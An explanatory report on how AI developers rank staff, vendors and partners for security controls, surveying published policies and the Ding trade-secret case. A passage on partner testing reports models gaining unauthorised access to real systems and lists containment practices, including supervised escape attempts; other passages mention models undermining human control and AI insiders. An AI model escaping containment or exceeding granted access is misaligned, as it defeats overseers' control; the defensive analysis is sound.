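# Prioritising security controls for AI developers' staff, vendors and partner organisations

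## Assets, people and the criteria for ranking them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. An access holder is a person or firm with permission to use a developer's computer systems, models or premises, such as an employee, contractor, supplier or partner organisation. Access holders can harm the developer on purpose or by mistake, and a thief who takes over an access holder's account can do much the same damage. Security controls make such harm less likely, but they also cost money, slow research and strain relations with the people under them. No developer can apply the strictest controls to everyone, so each has to choose where to apply them first.

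### What there is to protect

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are expensive to produce but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost but still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure of the network before training), though an expert may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief can then run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and a copy that large is easier to notice or block.

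Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, have no such bulk. They sit in code, documents and people's heads. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Experts at their workshop agreed that an idea that compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Stolen weights give the thief one working model at once, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Some insights keep their value for years, but others lose it within weeks, when a rival finds the same thing independently.

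Access to an unreleased model is also an asset. Without copying any files, a tester or early customer can use the model's abilities before the developer has finished its safeguards. Each answer also reveals a little about the weights, and researchers have used ordinary customer access to recover one component of some OpenAI models (the embedding matrices, which turn pieces of text into numbers). Experts differ widely on how much more could be extracted this way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may also show one team's secret methods to an employee who isn't allowed to open that team's files.

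Credentials, meaning passwords, encryption keys and login tokens, have little value in themselves but give access to everything else. People leave them unprotected. The same study cites an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, contain an unprotected credential. An intruder who gets into a minor account will typically search it for the credentials of a more powerful one, which security engineers call privilege escalation.

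### Who holds access

Few employees need to read the weights directly. Many more need to know how the model works, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers making it run faster, so a developer can restrict access to its weights much more easily than access to its insights. Contractors often do the same work as employees on shorter agreements.

A supplier (or vendor) is an outside firm that the developer pays for goods or services, such as data labelling or software. Some suppliers have broad, standing access, such as RAND's examples of code-hosting services and security tools that read a company's code. Others have access only for a particular job, such as specialists hired to help configure the developer's servers. A partner is an outside organisation that works with the developer's models or systems, such as an evaluator that tests them, a cloud host or a customer with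 early access. A partner may even hold the model's weights, as in one setting RAND considers, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises.

When employees leave, the company can close their accounts and take back their laptops, but they keep what they know and may not realise which parts of it the company regards as secret.

### Kinds of insider

In this section, an insider is anyone with access who harms the developer through that access, on purpose or by mistake. This follows a definition from US national security, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), under which an insider may do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes an insider more narrowly as a person who betrays the trust that came with access. Both works are mainly about AI systems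 as insiders, but the definitions come from the management of people. The wider one is more useful for ranking people because a developer that loses its model weights loses the same thing whether or not the employee meant it to happen.

A careless insider might keep a copy of the code on a home computer, leave a database open to the internet or describe an unpublished technique to a friendly stranger at a conference. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people with no bad intent.

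Malicious insiders act out of grievance or conviction, for money, or to get ahead at a rival firm. Better passwords don't stop them, because they already have valid ones.

An employee may be loyal until a state recruits or coerces them. According to RAND, people who run such operations often begin by looking for someone with access who is "vulnerable or influential in some way". They can hide whom they work for by posing as a business contact or an academic, and they can fit their story to the target's beliefs. For example, they might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast about a plan to slow it down. Coercion can begin with a trivial favour, such as copying one file, which the handler later describes as a serious offence and threatens to report. A patient state can also train its agent before that person applies for the job.

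An attacker who steals an honest employee's account is not an insider, but their activity looks like the employee's own on the developer's systems. Limiting what the account can reach helps against both this attacker and a malicious employee. RAND notes that reducing the number of people with authorised access to the weights also reduces the risk from attackers who masquerade as insiders. A background check doesn't help against account theft, because the account's owner is trustworthy. The threat a developer fears most therefore affects which controls it should choose, as well as whom it should apply them to.

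### Controls and what they cost

Access restriction limits what a person or firm can do. Under its basic rule, least privilege, each user gets only the permissions their work requires and loses them when the work ends. Compartmentalisation applies the same idea to whole bodies of knowledge, dividing information, people and systems so that no one can reach more than their work requires. Two-party authorisation requires a second person to approve a sensitive action, such as exporting weights. A lone insider then has to deceive or recruit a colleague, and a thief has to take over two accounts.

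The main drawback of these controls is delay. Somebody has to be available to give the second approval, and a researcher who cannot see the next team's results may repeat its failed experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a strict regime in which nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They regard it as particularly difficult for AI research, where people often have to combine ideas from several areas.

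Monitoring leaves people's permissions in place and tracks how they use them. Systems log each contact with the weights, software flags unusual behaviour, and security staff investigate the alarms. Both the software and the staff cost money, and a false alarm puts an innocent colleague under suspicion. Monitoring also tends to catch problems late. A large transfer of weights may take long enough for someone to interrupt it, but logs don't record secrets shared in private conversation.

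Vetting means checking whether a person or firm is trustworthy, both before and after the developer gives them access. For an employee it may start with screening at hiring, and for a supplier it may be a review of the firm's own security. Stricter forms extend to private life. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list duties to report relationships, limits on foreign travel and clearance to government standards, some of which a company may be unable to arrange without government help. Vetting delays the start of work and can drive away candidates who dislike the questions.

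The same study describes these burdens as lost speed and flexibility and gives no monetary figures. Its experts mostly agreed that the strictest measures were disruptive and that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether a particular developer's secrets justified the disruption.

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the strength of attacker each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000, SL2 professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, SL3 crime syndicates and insiders, SL4 the standard operations of leading state agencies, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states, with budgets of up to $1 billion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same levels to algorithmic insights, so a developer can choose one target level for its weights and another for its insights.

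A developer that has picked its level still has to decide which measures to take first. The 2026 study deliberately does not rank the measures within a level, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. Developers have to make the same comparison for people and firms, and four criteria help.

### The four criteria

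Access breadth is the number of sensitive systems and assets an access holder may use directly. An engineer who can read the weights, the training code and the experiment records has broader access than one who can read only the training code. It is the easiest criterion to measure because the developer's permission lists record most of this access, though they leave out what people learn in meetings.

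Network position is an access holder's place among the links through which a compromise could spread. A help-desk worker who can reset passwords may have no permission to open anything important, but whoever controls that worker's account can reset the password of someone who does. A ranking by breadth of access alone would put the help desk near the bottom despite this risk.

Exposure is how likely an access holder is to be the target of attack, deception, recruitment or coercion. It is raised by a public profile, a job that involves opening files from strangers, and anything an attacker could use as leverage over the person, including threats to family. A completely loyal employee can be highly exposed, so exposure does not measure disloyalty.

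The contact structure is the pattern of who deals with whom, or which account can reach which system, over a stated period. Stability is how far that structure, and a ranking based on it, stays the same over time. People change teams, projects end and suppliers come and go. Good security practice also makes a ranking go out of date sooner, because a developer that removes old permissions promptly will have a different list of powerful accounts a few months later. Much of the evidence on position and stability comes from outside AI companies, which limits how directly a developer can use it.

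### The value of a control

A simple formula brings the criteria together:

value of a control = (p0 − p1) × H / c

Here p0 is the chance that someone, either the access holder or a thief, misuses the access holder's permissions within a year if the developer does nothing new, and p1 is the same chance with the control in place. H is the harm such misuse could cause, in any units the developer chooses, and c is the yearly cost of the control, including lost working time. The result is the harm avoided per unit of cost.

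Suppose a developer can afford one more control and must choose whether to apply it to a custodian of the weights or to a recruiter. The recruiter opens attachments from strangers all day but can reach little beyond personnel files. For either person, the control costs one unit a year and halves the chance of misuse.

| Access holder | p0 | p1 | H | c | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights custodian | 1% | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1 | 5 |
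| Recruiter | 10% | 5% | 20 | 1 | 1 |

The custodian should get the control even though the recruiter is ten times as likely to be the way in, because the harm within the custodian's reach is fifty times as great. Breadth and position raise that harm (H). Exposure raises the likelihood of being the way in (p0), which gives a control more risk to remove.

All these inputs are invented, and real ones are hard to find. If the custodian's true p0 were 0.2%, the two values would be equal, and hardly anyone could tell a yearly chance of 0.2% from one of 1% using a company's records. PNNL's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), a report from a US national laboratory about nuclear facilities, lists scarce data among the difficulties of detecting insiders, and there is little reason to expect AI companies to have more. The expert scores in RAND's 2024 report cannot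 replace this data because they rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation is to succeed with one type of attack, and do not include how often anyone tries. There is even less data for H, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to quantify the damage from the theft of particular insights.

The formula also treats each access holder separately, although attackers can switch from one to another. If either of two custodians can export the weights alone, a strict control on one may only send the attacker to the other, in which case the developer gets far less than 5 units for its money. A control that covers both, such as two-party authorisation for every export, avoids this problem but adds delay.

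Stability determines how long the estimates hold. If the custodian moves to a job without access to the weights after three months, but the developer keeps paying for the control for the full year, the developer gets a quarter of the protection at the full price. The value drops from 5 to 1.25, barely above the recruiter's. The custodian's successor has access to the weights but isn't covered by the control. Attaching the control to the role rather than the person would have prevented this, at least where the role itself lasts.

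## What AI developers say they do

Several frontier AI developers publish documents about how they protect their models. These are the developers' own accounts of what they have promised, planned or completed. Outsiders can learn from them which people and firms a developer has in mind and which attackers it doesn't claim to stop, but not whether the controls work.

### Protection that depends on the model

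The main public documents are safety frameworks, in which a developer explains how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Eleven of the companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), had measures to protect model weights.

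Most of these companies tie stronger protection to what a model can do. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a model with "High" capability as one that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing such a model and suitable security while developing it. For a "Critical" model, which opens up a new kind of threat, it requires safeguards during development even if it never plans a release. Google DeepMind has similar levels for misuse, for the automation of AI research and for models that act against their developers' wishes. Meta bases its thresholds on how much a model would help someone carry out particular catastrophic scenarios, and xAI describes numerical thresholds for malicious use and loss of control.

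Thresholds of this kind help a developer decide which model to protect and how strongly. They relate to H, the possible harm, in the formula from the previous section. They don't help the developer decide which of two people working on the same model to prioritise for security controls, which is the harder part of the problem.

METR defines weight security as measures to keep unauthorised actors away from the weights. This covers a thief with a stolen password, but it fits an employee who misuses valid permissions less well. OpenAI acknowledges the threat from insiders. Its framework, as quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), requires safeguards robust to malicious actors "either internal or external". The paper also quotes Google DeepMind on high-stakes internal uses of its models, but that passage is about a model that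 might undermine human control, not a disloyal employee.

These frameworks also change quickly. METR's comparison covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic issued five more versions between February and July 2026. The other companies' frameworks may also have changed since December 2025.

### Anthropic's controls on its own staff

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it introduced in September 2023. The October 2024 entry lists many planned security controls for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the set of protections Anthropic would apply to models above certain capability thresholds. Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding, though it said many of the controls were already in place.

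Under these plans, employees would have different clearance levels, and each role would have its own permissions. The permissions would cover training techniques and hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose before training) as well as weights, so Anthropic meant to protect algorithmic insights too. Researchers would normally work through tools that gave them no direct access to the weights. Anyone who needed direct access would have to give a reason, confirm their identity with a hardware device and get another employee's approval. The access would be temporary and as narrow as possible.

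Monitoring would also concentrate on the most valuable assets. Security staff would check access to the weights and to important intellectual property by hand, aided by automated alarms. They would also plant decoys, including fake model weights. No one has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so an alarm from one is less likely to be false than an alarm about something such as unusual working hours. Outside specialists would test the defences by simulating attacks by insiders and through software suppliers.

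Access breadth is the criterion that best explains this list, since the controls get stricter as a person gets closer to the weights. Anthropic comes close to considering network position once, when it says that compartments should limit the "blast radius" of an attack, meaning how far the damage can spread from the first system an attacker controls. However, it planned to draw the compartments around types of asset, which doesn't identify the people whose accounts connect the compartments, such as help-desk staff. Exposure appears mainly in the plan to search premises for hidden surveillance devices, with extra searches around particular events or threats.

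In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic reported on work it had finished. It said its security team began a company-wide effort in early April because the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The reasons included Mythos, a model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and the number of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) working inside the company.

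Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Standing access lasts until somebody removes it, so an intruder who takes over an account can use it at any time. This applies equally to automated accounts, which a ranking that lists only people would miss. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating.

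According to the post, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic doesn't give the number of accounts with standing access before or after the change, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

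### The insiders Anthropic does not claim to stop

The original ASL-3 standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (very capable people whom a government has recruited or coerced). On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude any sophisticated or state-compromised insider, and described the change as a minor revision.

The change is larger than it looks, because the standard previously excluded only insiders who were both sophisticated and working for a state. It now excludes insiders who meet either condition. The standard no longer covers an engineer who steals code over a private grievance and knows how to hide the theft, even if no government is involved. It also no longer covers an office worker with no technical skill whom a foreign intelligence service has blackmailed into connecting a device to the network.

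The exclusion makes the standard weakest for some of the employees who matter most, but how many people it covers depends on what "sophisticated" means. If the word refers to technical skill, the exclusion could cover a large part of the engineering staff. If it refers to how much a person can already access, the exclusion covers the people who could do the most harm, and a ranking by breadth of access would put them first.

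Anthropic still applies controls to the people this exclusion covers. A skilled engineer, for example, needs a colleague's approval to reach the weights, and that may well stop some thefts. But Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls are enough against such a person. The name ASL-3 can mislead, because the standard differs from SL3 on RAND's scale, which a developer should reach only if it can stop insiders.

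Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, still excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3, in a passage that Delaney and colleagues quote. Anthropic's reason was that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This is a fairly candid admission, which a company that wanted only to look secure would probably have left out.

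Anthropic rewrote its policy that same month and has since revised it several times. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. The main text does not extend those protections to cover sophisticated insiders.

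Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter. They apply once AI systems can replace a company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or once they dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic argues that even malicious employees with the highest level of access should then gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require strong compartmentalisation, controls or monitoring for employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO". The standard covers staff of any skill level. It excludes only attackers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, whom developers would not have to treat as threats to each other's weights.

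Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if careful companies stop to add protections while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace of development. It does make some commitments that depend on its competitors' actions. For example, if it has clear evidence that it alone has, or is about to have, a model this capable, it will delay development as needed until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

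This reasoning applies better to a long pause in training than to controls on insiders. Requiring a second approval for the chief executive's access takes a few minutes, and a company could introduce that rule without falling behind anyone. The reasoning applies more to strict compartments, which slow research every day. The point about competitors also has some merit, because a thief who can steal a similar model from a less careful company gains little from attacking the careful one.

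Anthropic plans more internal monitoring. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on October 19, 2026, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 1, 2027. It plans to use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. The company grades itself against these public goals, but they are not firm commitments.

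If the records are complete, Anthropic will no longer have to choose whose activity to log. It will still have to choose which alarms its staff investigate first, and a ranking of access holders could help with that. Staff can also misjudge the alarms they investigate. In the August post, Anthropic said that reviewers for a separate system, which monitors the tasks it uses to train models, sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

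Anthropic is also testing how much productivity its staff would lose under the far stricter security of isolated networks. In May 2026 it doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments for these tests, but it had prioritised other work over the matching physical security.

### Contractors, suppliers and partners

Access to sensitive information at Anthropic sometimes depends on employment status. The company shares its unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a formal role in its governance. Under its policy, at least 200 employees receive unredacted risk reports, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with very few redactions.

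This wide circulation is meant to let employees who have read the full report object if the public version leaves out something important. A developer that showed its safety documents only to a few trusted people would reduce the risk of a leak, but it would also exclude most of the people who could notice a misleading claim.

The supplier measures in the 2024 plans deal mostly with the goods suppliers deliver. Anthropic planned to keep an inventory of all the software it uses, scan incoming packages for security problems and require records of where each package came from. It also planned to buy employees' computers directly from vetted manufacturers. These measures could catch a tampered program or laptop, but they give little protection against a supplier's employee who has a valid account on the developer's systems.

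Partners get more individual attention. In the same plans, Anthropic described an "enhanced due diligence process" for organisations that want to use its models with weaker safeguards, for example to test the models' safety. Anthropic would judge how trustworthy each organisation was and how beneficial its project would be. This closer check would make up for the weaker safeguards.

By August 2026 Anthropic had a more detailed set of rules for one group of partners. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests in an outside company's environment, where somebody had left the internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following practices:

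- Run the tests in a hardened, isolated environment with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Let the model try to escape from the environment under close human supervision before the real tests begin.
- Tell the model exactly which targets and actions are in scope.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes out of scope.

Customers who use models with normal safeguards don't have to follow these practices. Anthropic is preparing similar ones for partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards. It therefore applies its strictest rules to the outside organisations whose models have the fewest restrictions. All four practices guard against the model, and none involves checking the testers. The practices also don't apply to data-labelling firms, whose contractors had obtained a key to Anthropic's models in another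 incident, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic checks that the outside individuals who review its risk reports are independent. Its policy bars reviewers and their superiors from having a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. A reviewer could meet all of these rules and still be an easy target for a foreign intelligence service, which would be interested in someone who reads almost unredacted accounts of a developer's defences. Such access is likely to grow, because Anthropic has committed to embedding outside evaluators who will see more internal information than evaluators usually do.

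### What the industry recommends

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit organisation. In testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, its executive director listed six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). xAI is not among them.

The Forum bases its recommendations on what its members have published and on conversations with their security experts. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices is therefore a statement of what these companies agree on, not an independent check of what they do. For insiders, the Forum recommends that developers:

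- apply least privilege, and have two or more administrators cooperate on critical tasks;
- keep credentials, permissions and access records accurate and up to date;
- log what users do and look for unusual activity;
- label sensitive information;
- train employees to recognise insider threats and hold one another accountable.

It adds two general principles that affect staff. Separation of duties means splitting a task so that no single person or team can make a change with broad effects. "Zero trust" means checking the identity of users and their devices continuously, even when they connect from the company's network.

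The Frontier Model Forum recommends clear rules of acceptable use for any third party that tests or evaluates a model. If another company distributes the model, the Forum recommends that the licence require that company to apply the developer's security controls to its own systems, and that the developer enforce the licence.

Most of this is ordinary good practice in computer security. Meserole defended that approach before the subcommittee, saying that new AI capabilities do not demand new security practices. He may be right about the controls themselves, since the measures RAND recommends for its security levels also draw heavily on established methods. But least privilege applies to every user, and a company with thousands of accounts to clean up still has to decide which to fix first. The Forum offers no order of priority, and notes that its recommendations may not suit every firm or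 situation.

### A proposal for reporting insider risk

Delaney and colleagues propose that developers send regulators regular reports on the risks of the models they use internally. New laws in California and New York and a European code of practice already require some such reporting but leave developers a lot of discretion over the details. The proposal covers both AI systems that misbehave and insider threats from employees and contractors. It goes beyond current industry practice on insider threats because Delaney and colleagues regard the existing reporting as a safety gap.

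They divide the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means refers to what the insider could do with the model. A developer would report whether its internal model refuses harmful requests from authorised staff, and how much more it helps with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do.

On motive, a developer would summarise its background checks for high-risk roles and list violations of security rules, whether or not they were malicious. It would also describe how it identifies and responds to worrying behaviour and, where employment and privacy law allow, report the total number of people it flagged. Delaney and colleagues accept that even excellent checks on staff will miss some foreign agents.

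The evidence on opportunity is the most useful for setting priorities. The developer would give the approximate number of employees and contractors at each level of access, with separate levels for people who can send the model questions, people who can retrain it and people who can reach its weights. The weights of retired models would count too if those models were still highly capable. The developer would also report how many people can use versions with reduced safety filters. Reports would cover logging, approval rules, training against deception and coercion, and confidential channels for employees who think someone is targeting them. They would also include the results of simulated attacks, some involving an insider helped by a foreign intelligence service.

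These counts would measure the breadth of access across a whole company, which Anthropic's statement about standing access does not. They would be less useful for measuring the stability of access. A developer might report that 40 people had access to the weights in both March and June, even though half of them had been replaced in between. A regulator would need to know how many people had gained and lost access to judge whether an earlier ranking still held.

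Delaney and colleagues want a report at least every three months, with updated figures that include access counts. A developer whose safety argument no longer holds, for example after an unforeseen security incident, would have 14 days to send a new one.

Most of the evidence on human insiders would go into a confidential annex for regulators. Delaney and colleagues argue that a malicious insider could use details of access rules, monitoring and background checks to plan a theft. They point out that companies rarely publish security test results for the same reason. Someone who knows which actions trigger an alarm can avoid them. Even a count of people with access to the weights might help a foreign intelligence service estimate how many targets it has.

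Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders could not compare developers or notice when one weakened its controls, so the annex's usefulness would depend on the regulator. Delaney and colleagues say that the value of reporting depends on regulators' capacity to assess it. Confidentiality also gives limited protection against insiders who already know how the defences work. Anthropic's unredacted security roadmap, for example, is available to every full-time employee. The case for secrecy is stronger for detailed alarm settings than for a statement of which attackers a developer does not claim to stop, and Anthropic has already published such a statement.

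### Rankings and how often developers redo them

The table compares the statements and recommendations. The last column gives what seems to determine the strength of the controls. In most cases, this is inferred from the controls themselves.

| Source | People and firms concerned | Main controls | What determines their strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | Malicious actors inside and outside the company | Safeguards before release or during development | Capability of the model |
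| Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks, in METR's comparison | Unauthorised actors | Protection of model weights | Capability or risk level of the model |
| Anthropic, plans of 2024 | Employees, suppliers and partners | Clearance levels, temporary access, due diligence | Access breadth |
| Anthropic, recommendations to the industry in 2026 | Employees and contractors, including the CEO | Compartments, controls or monitoring | Capability of the model |
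| Anthropic, post of August 2026 | Human and automated accounts; outside testers | Less standing access; isolated and monitored tests | Access breadth; safeguards on the model |
| Anthropic, roadmap | Human and AI insiders | Central records searched by AI | Same for all critical development work |
| Frontier Model Forum | Employees, testers and distributors | Least privilege, joint approval, rules of use | Needs of each person's work |

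Anthropic's main policy text, public roadmap and August post contain no ranking of access holders by network position. The Forum doesn't recommend one, and Delaney and colleagues don't ask for one. The nine elements that METR identified as common to the twelve companies' frameworks do not include a ranking of staff or suppliers. METR's finding is only weak evidence that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI lack one, because a company could keep such a ranking without mentioning it in a framework about dangerous models.

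A developer that had a good ranking of the people through whom an attack could spread furthest would have strong reason to hide it, because the list would be as useful to a foreign intelligence service as to the developer's own security team. Anthropic says it removes details of its current protections from its public roadmap for this kind of reason. Developers may therefore have such rankings even if they don't mention them publicly.

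It is also unclear how often developers update access permissions. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and has to mention important changes in its protections, but this schedule doesn't cover reviews of who holds access. The Frontier Model Forum recommends security reviews of systems before they go into use, after significant changes and "periodically thereafter", without giving an interval. Temporary access partly makes up for the lack of a schedule, because a permission that expires automatically doesn't depend on anyone noticing that it is out of date. It helps less with permissions that people need every day, such as a help desk's power to reset passwords.

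## Thefts and intrusions through staff access

Court cases are a better source on breaches of developers' controls than the developers' published plans, which don't record how often breaches happen. In court, company investigators have to explain under oath what an employee could open and how they discovered the theft. One of the fullest records concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who copied documents about Google's AI computing systems while pursuing business ventures in China.

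### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google in May 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, where the company trains its AI models. A grand jury charged him in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged that he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account. The department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) raised the alleged number to more than 1,000 and the charges to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government. The secrets concerned Google's own AI chips, a custom networking card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, but did not include model weights.

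A San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on January 29, 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let those for trade-secret theft stand, according to *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (Reuters, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (MLex, 2026) quotes Chhabria's statement that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have government ties. The judge thought that by late 2023 Ding had formed only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

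On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage counts reinstated, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

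A jury therefore found that Ding committed the theft, though that finding is under appeal, and his intent to help the Chinese state is still only an allegation. This matters for Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which excludes insiders whom a state has compromised. A judge and a jury heard the same 11 days of evidence, including Ding's private messages, and disagreed about whether he meant to help a government. A company's security team has much less evidence, so it can hardly expect to tell in advance whether an insider is state-backed or self-interested.

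### What Ding could open

Ding's work required much of the access he misused. Prosecutors said his duties entitled him to confidential information about the data centres' hardware, their software and the AI models they supported. They also said Google limited access to the stolen secrets to employees whose duties related to the subject matter.

His lawyers, by contrast, argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that Google's system of confidentiality labels was incoherent, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The two accounts don't entirely conflict, since the lawyers spoke of many documents, not all of them. The jury also didn't have to decide whether Google followed least privilege, because the law requires only "reasonable measures" to protect a trade secret, which is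 a lower standard.

If the defence's figure is right for even some of the files, ranking people by breadth of access would have done little to protect those files, because 160,000 people would have ranked equally. Google would have done better to restrict the documents than to look for a dangerous reader among that many people.

The damage is also uncertain. Prosecutors argued that the documents let Ding skip large parts of the design process for an AI supercomputer. The Wire China, a news outlet, reported that a defence expert found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anyone. Both sides had the documents and strong reasons to examine them thoroughly, but they could not agree on H, the harm term in the formula for the value of a control.

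### How Google found out

The dates below come from the superseding indictment and The Wire China's report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | Ding starts talking to a recruiter in China |
| May 2022 | He has a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, and makes his first uploads on May 21 |
| June 2022 | Rongshu offers him the post of chief technology officer |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | He stays in China, where he meets investors |
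| May 2023 | He makes the last of the main uploads on May 2 and has founded his own company, Zhisuan, by May 30 |
| November 24, 2023 | He presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| December 2, 2023 | He uploads more files, and Google notices |
| December 8, 2023 | He tells a Google investigator that he isn't leaving |
| December 26, 2023 | He resigns |
| December 28–29, 2023 | Google hears about the Beijing presentation and suspends his access |

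Google's monitoring first detected Ding's uploads about 18 months after he began them. Security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files, some with information about Google employees, and suspected he might be about to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator asked him on a video call whether he had another job. Ding said no and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. The investigator then closed the case, unaware that Ding had already uploaded more than 14,000 pages.

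Three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google about the presentation in Beijing. Google suspended Ding's access within about an hour, searched his activity history and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on January 6, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Google's logs contained the evidence long before anyone read it. At the trial, the company's security staff explained that one monitoring program alone recorded six million uploads and downloads a day. If only one in 10,000 of these raised an alarm, staff would have 600 alarms to check every day. Ding had also copied the documents in a way that removed information the software used to recognise confidential material.

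Google also had a system to compare where employees logged in with where they used their access badges. An intern scanned Ding's badge at the California office while Ding was in China, and Google failed to flag the mismatch, according to The Wire China. Such mismatches are easy to ignore when many innocent employees cause them, and the intern testified that employees often scanned badges for each other after the company told them to return to the office.

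Google might have caught Ding sooner if it had required investigators to read the full upload history of anyone with access to highly valuable secrets before accepting their explanation and closing the case. More logging would probably not have helped. Such a rule would add work only in the small number of cases where someone had already triggered an alarm. It would also give investigators a better idea of the loss. Google knew of 66 files in early December 2023, while prosecutors alleged the theft of more than 500 in March 2024 and more than 1,000 in February 2025.

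### Where Ding would have ranked

Ranking staff by breadth of access would have placed Ding fairly high, since his work covered chips, networking and the software that connects them. Seniority would have been a poor substitute for access breadth. Google described him as junior, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets while working with Chinese companies* (2024), and The Wire China called him mid-level. Network position would have added little, because he copied what his own account could already open.

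In hindsight, Ding's exposure to outside recruitment was the clearest warning sign, but Google couldn't see most of it. The recruiter contacted him through a private messaging service and introduced him to six Chinese companies between 2021 and early 2022. Screening at hiring would have missed these conversations too, because they began 15 months after he started work.

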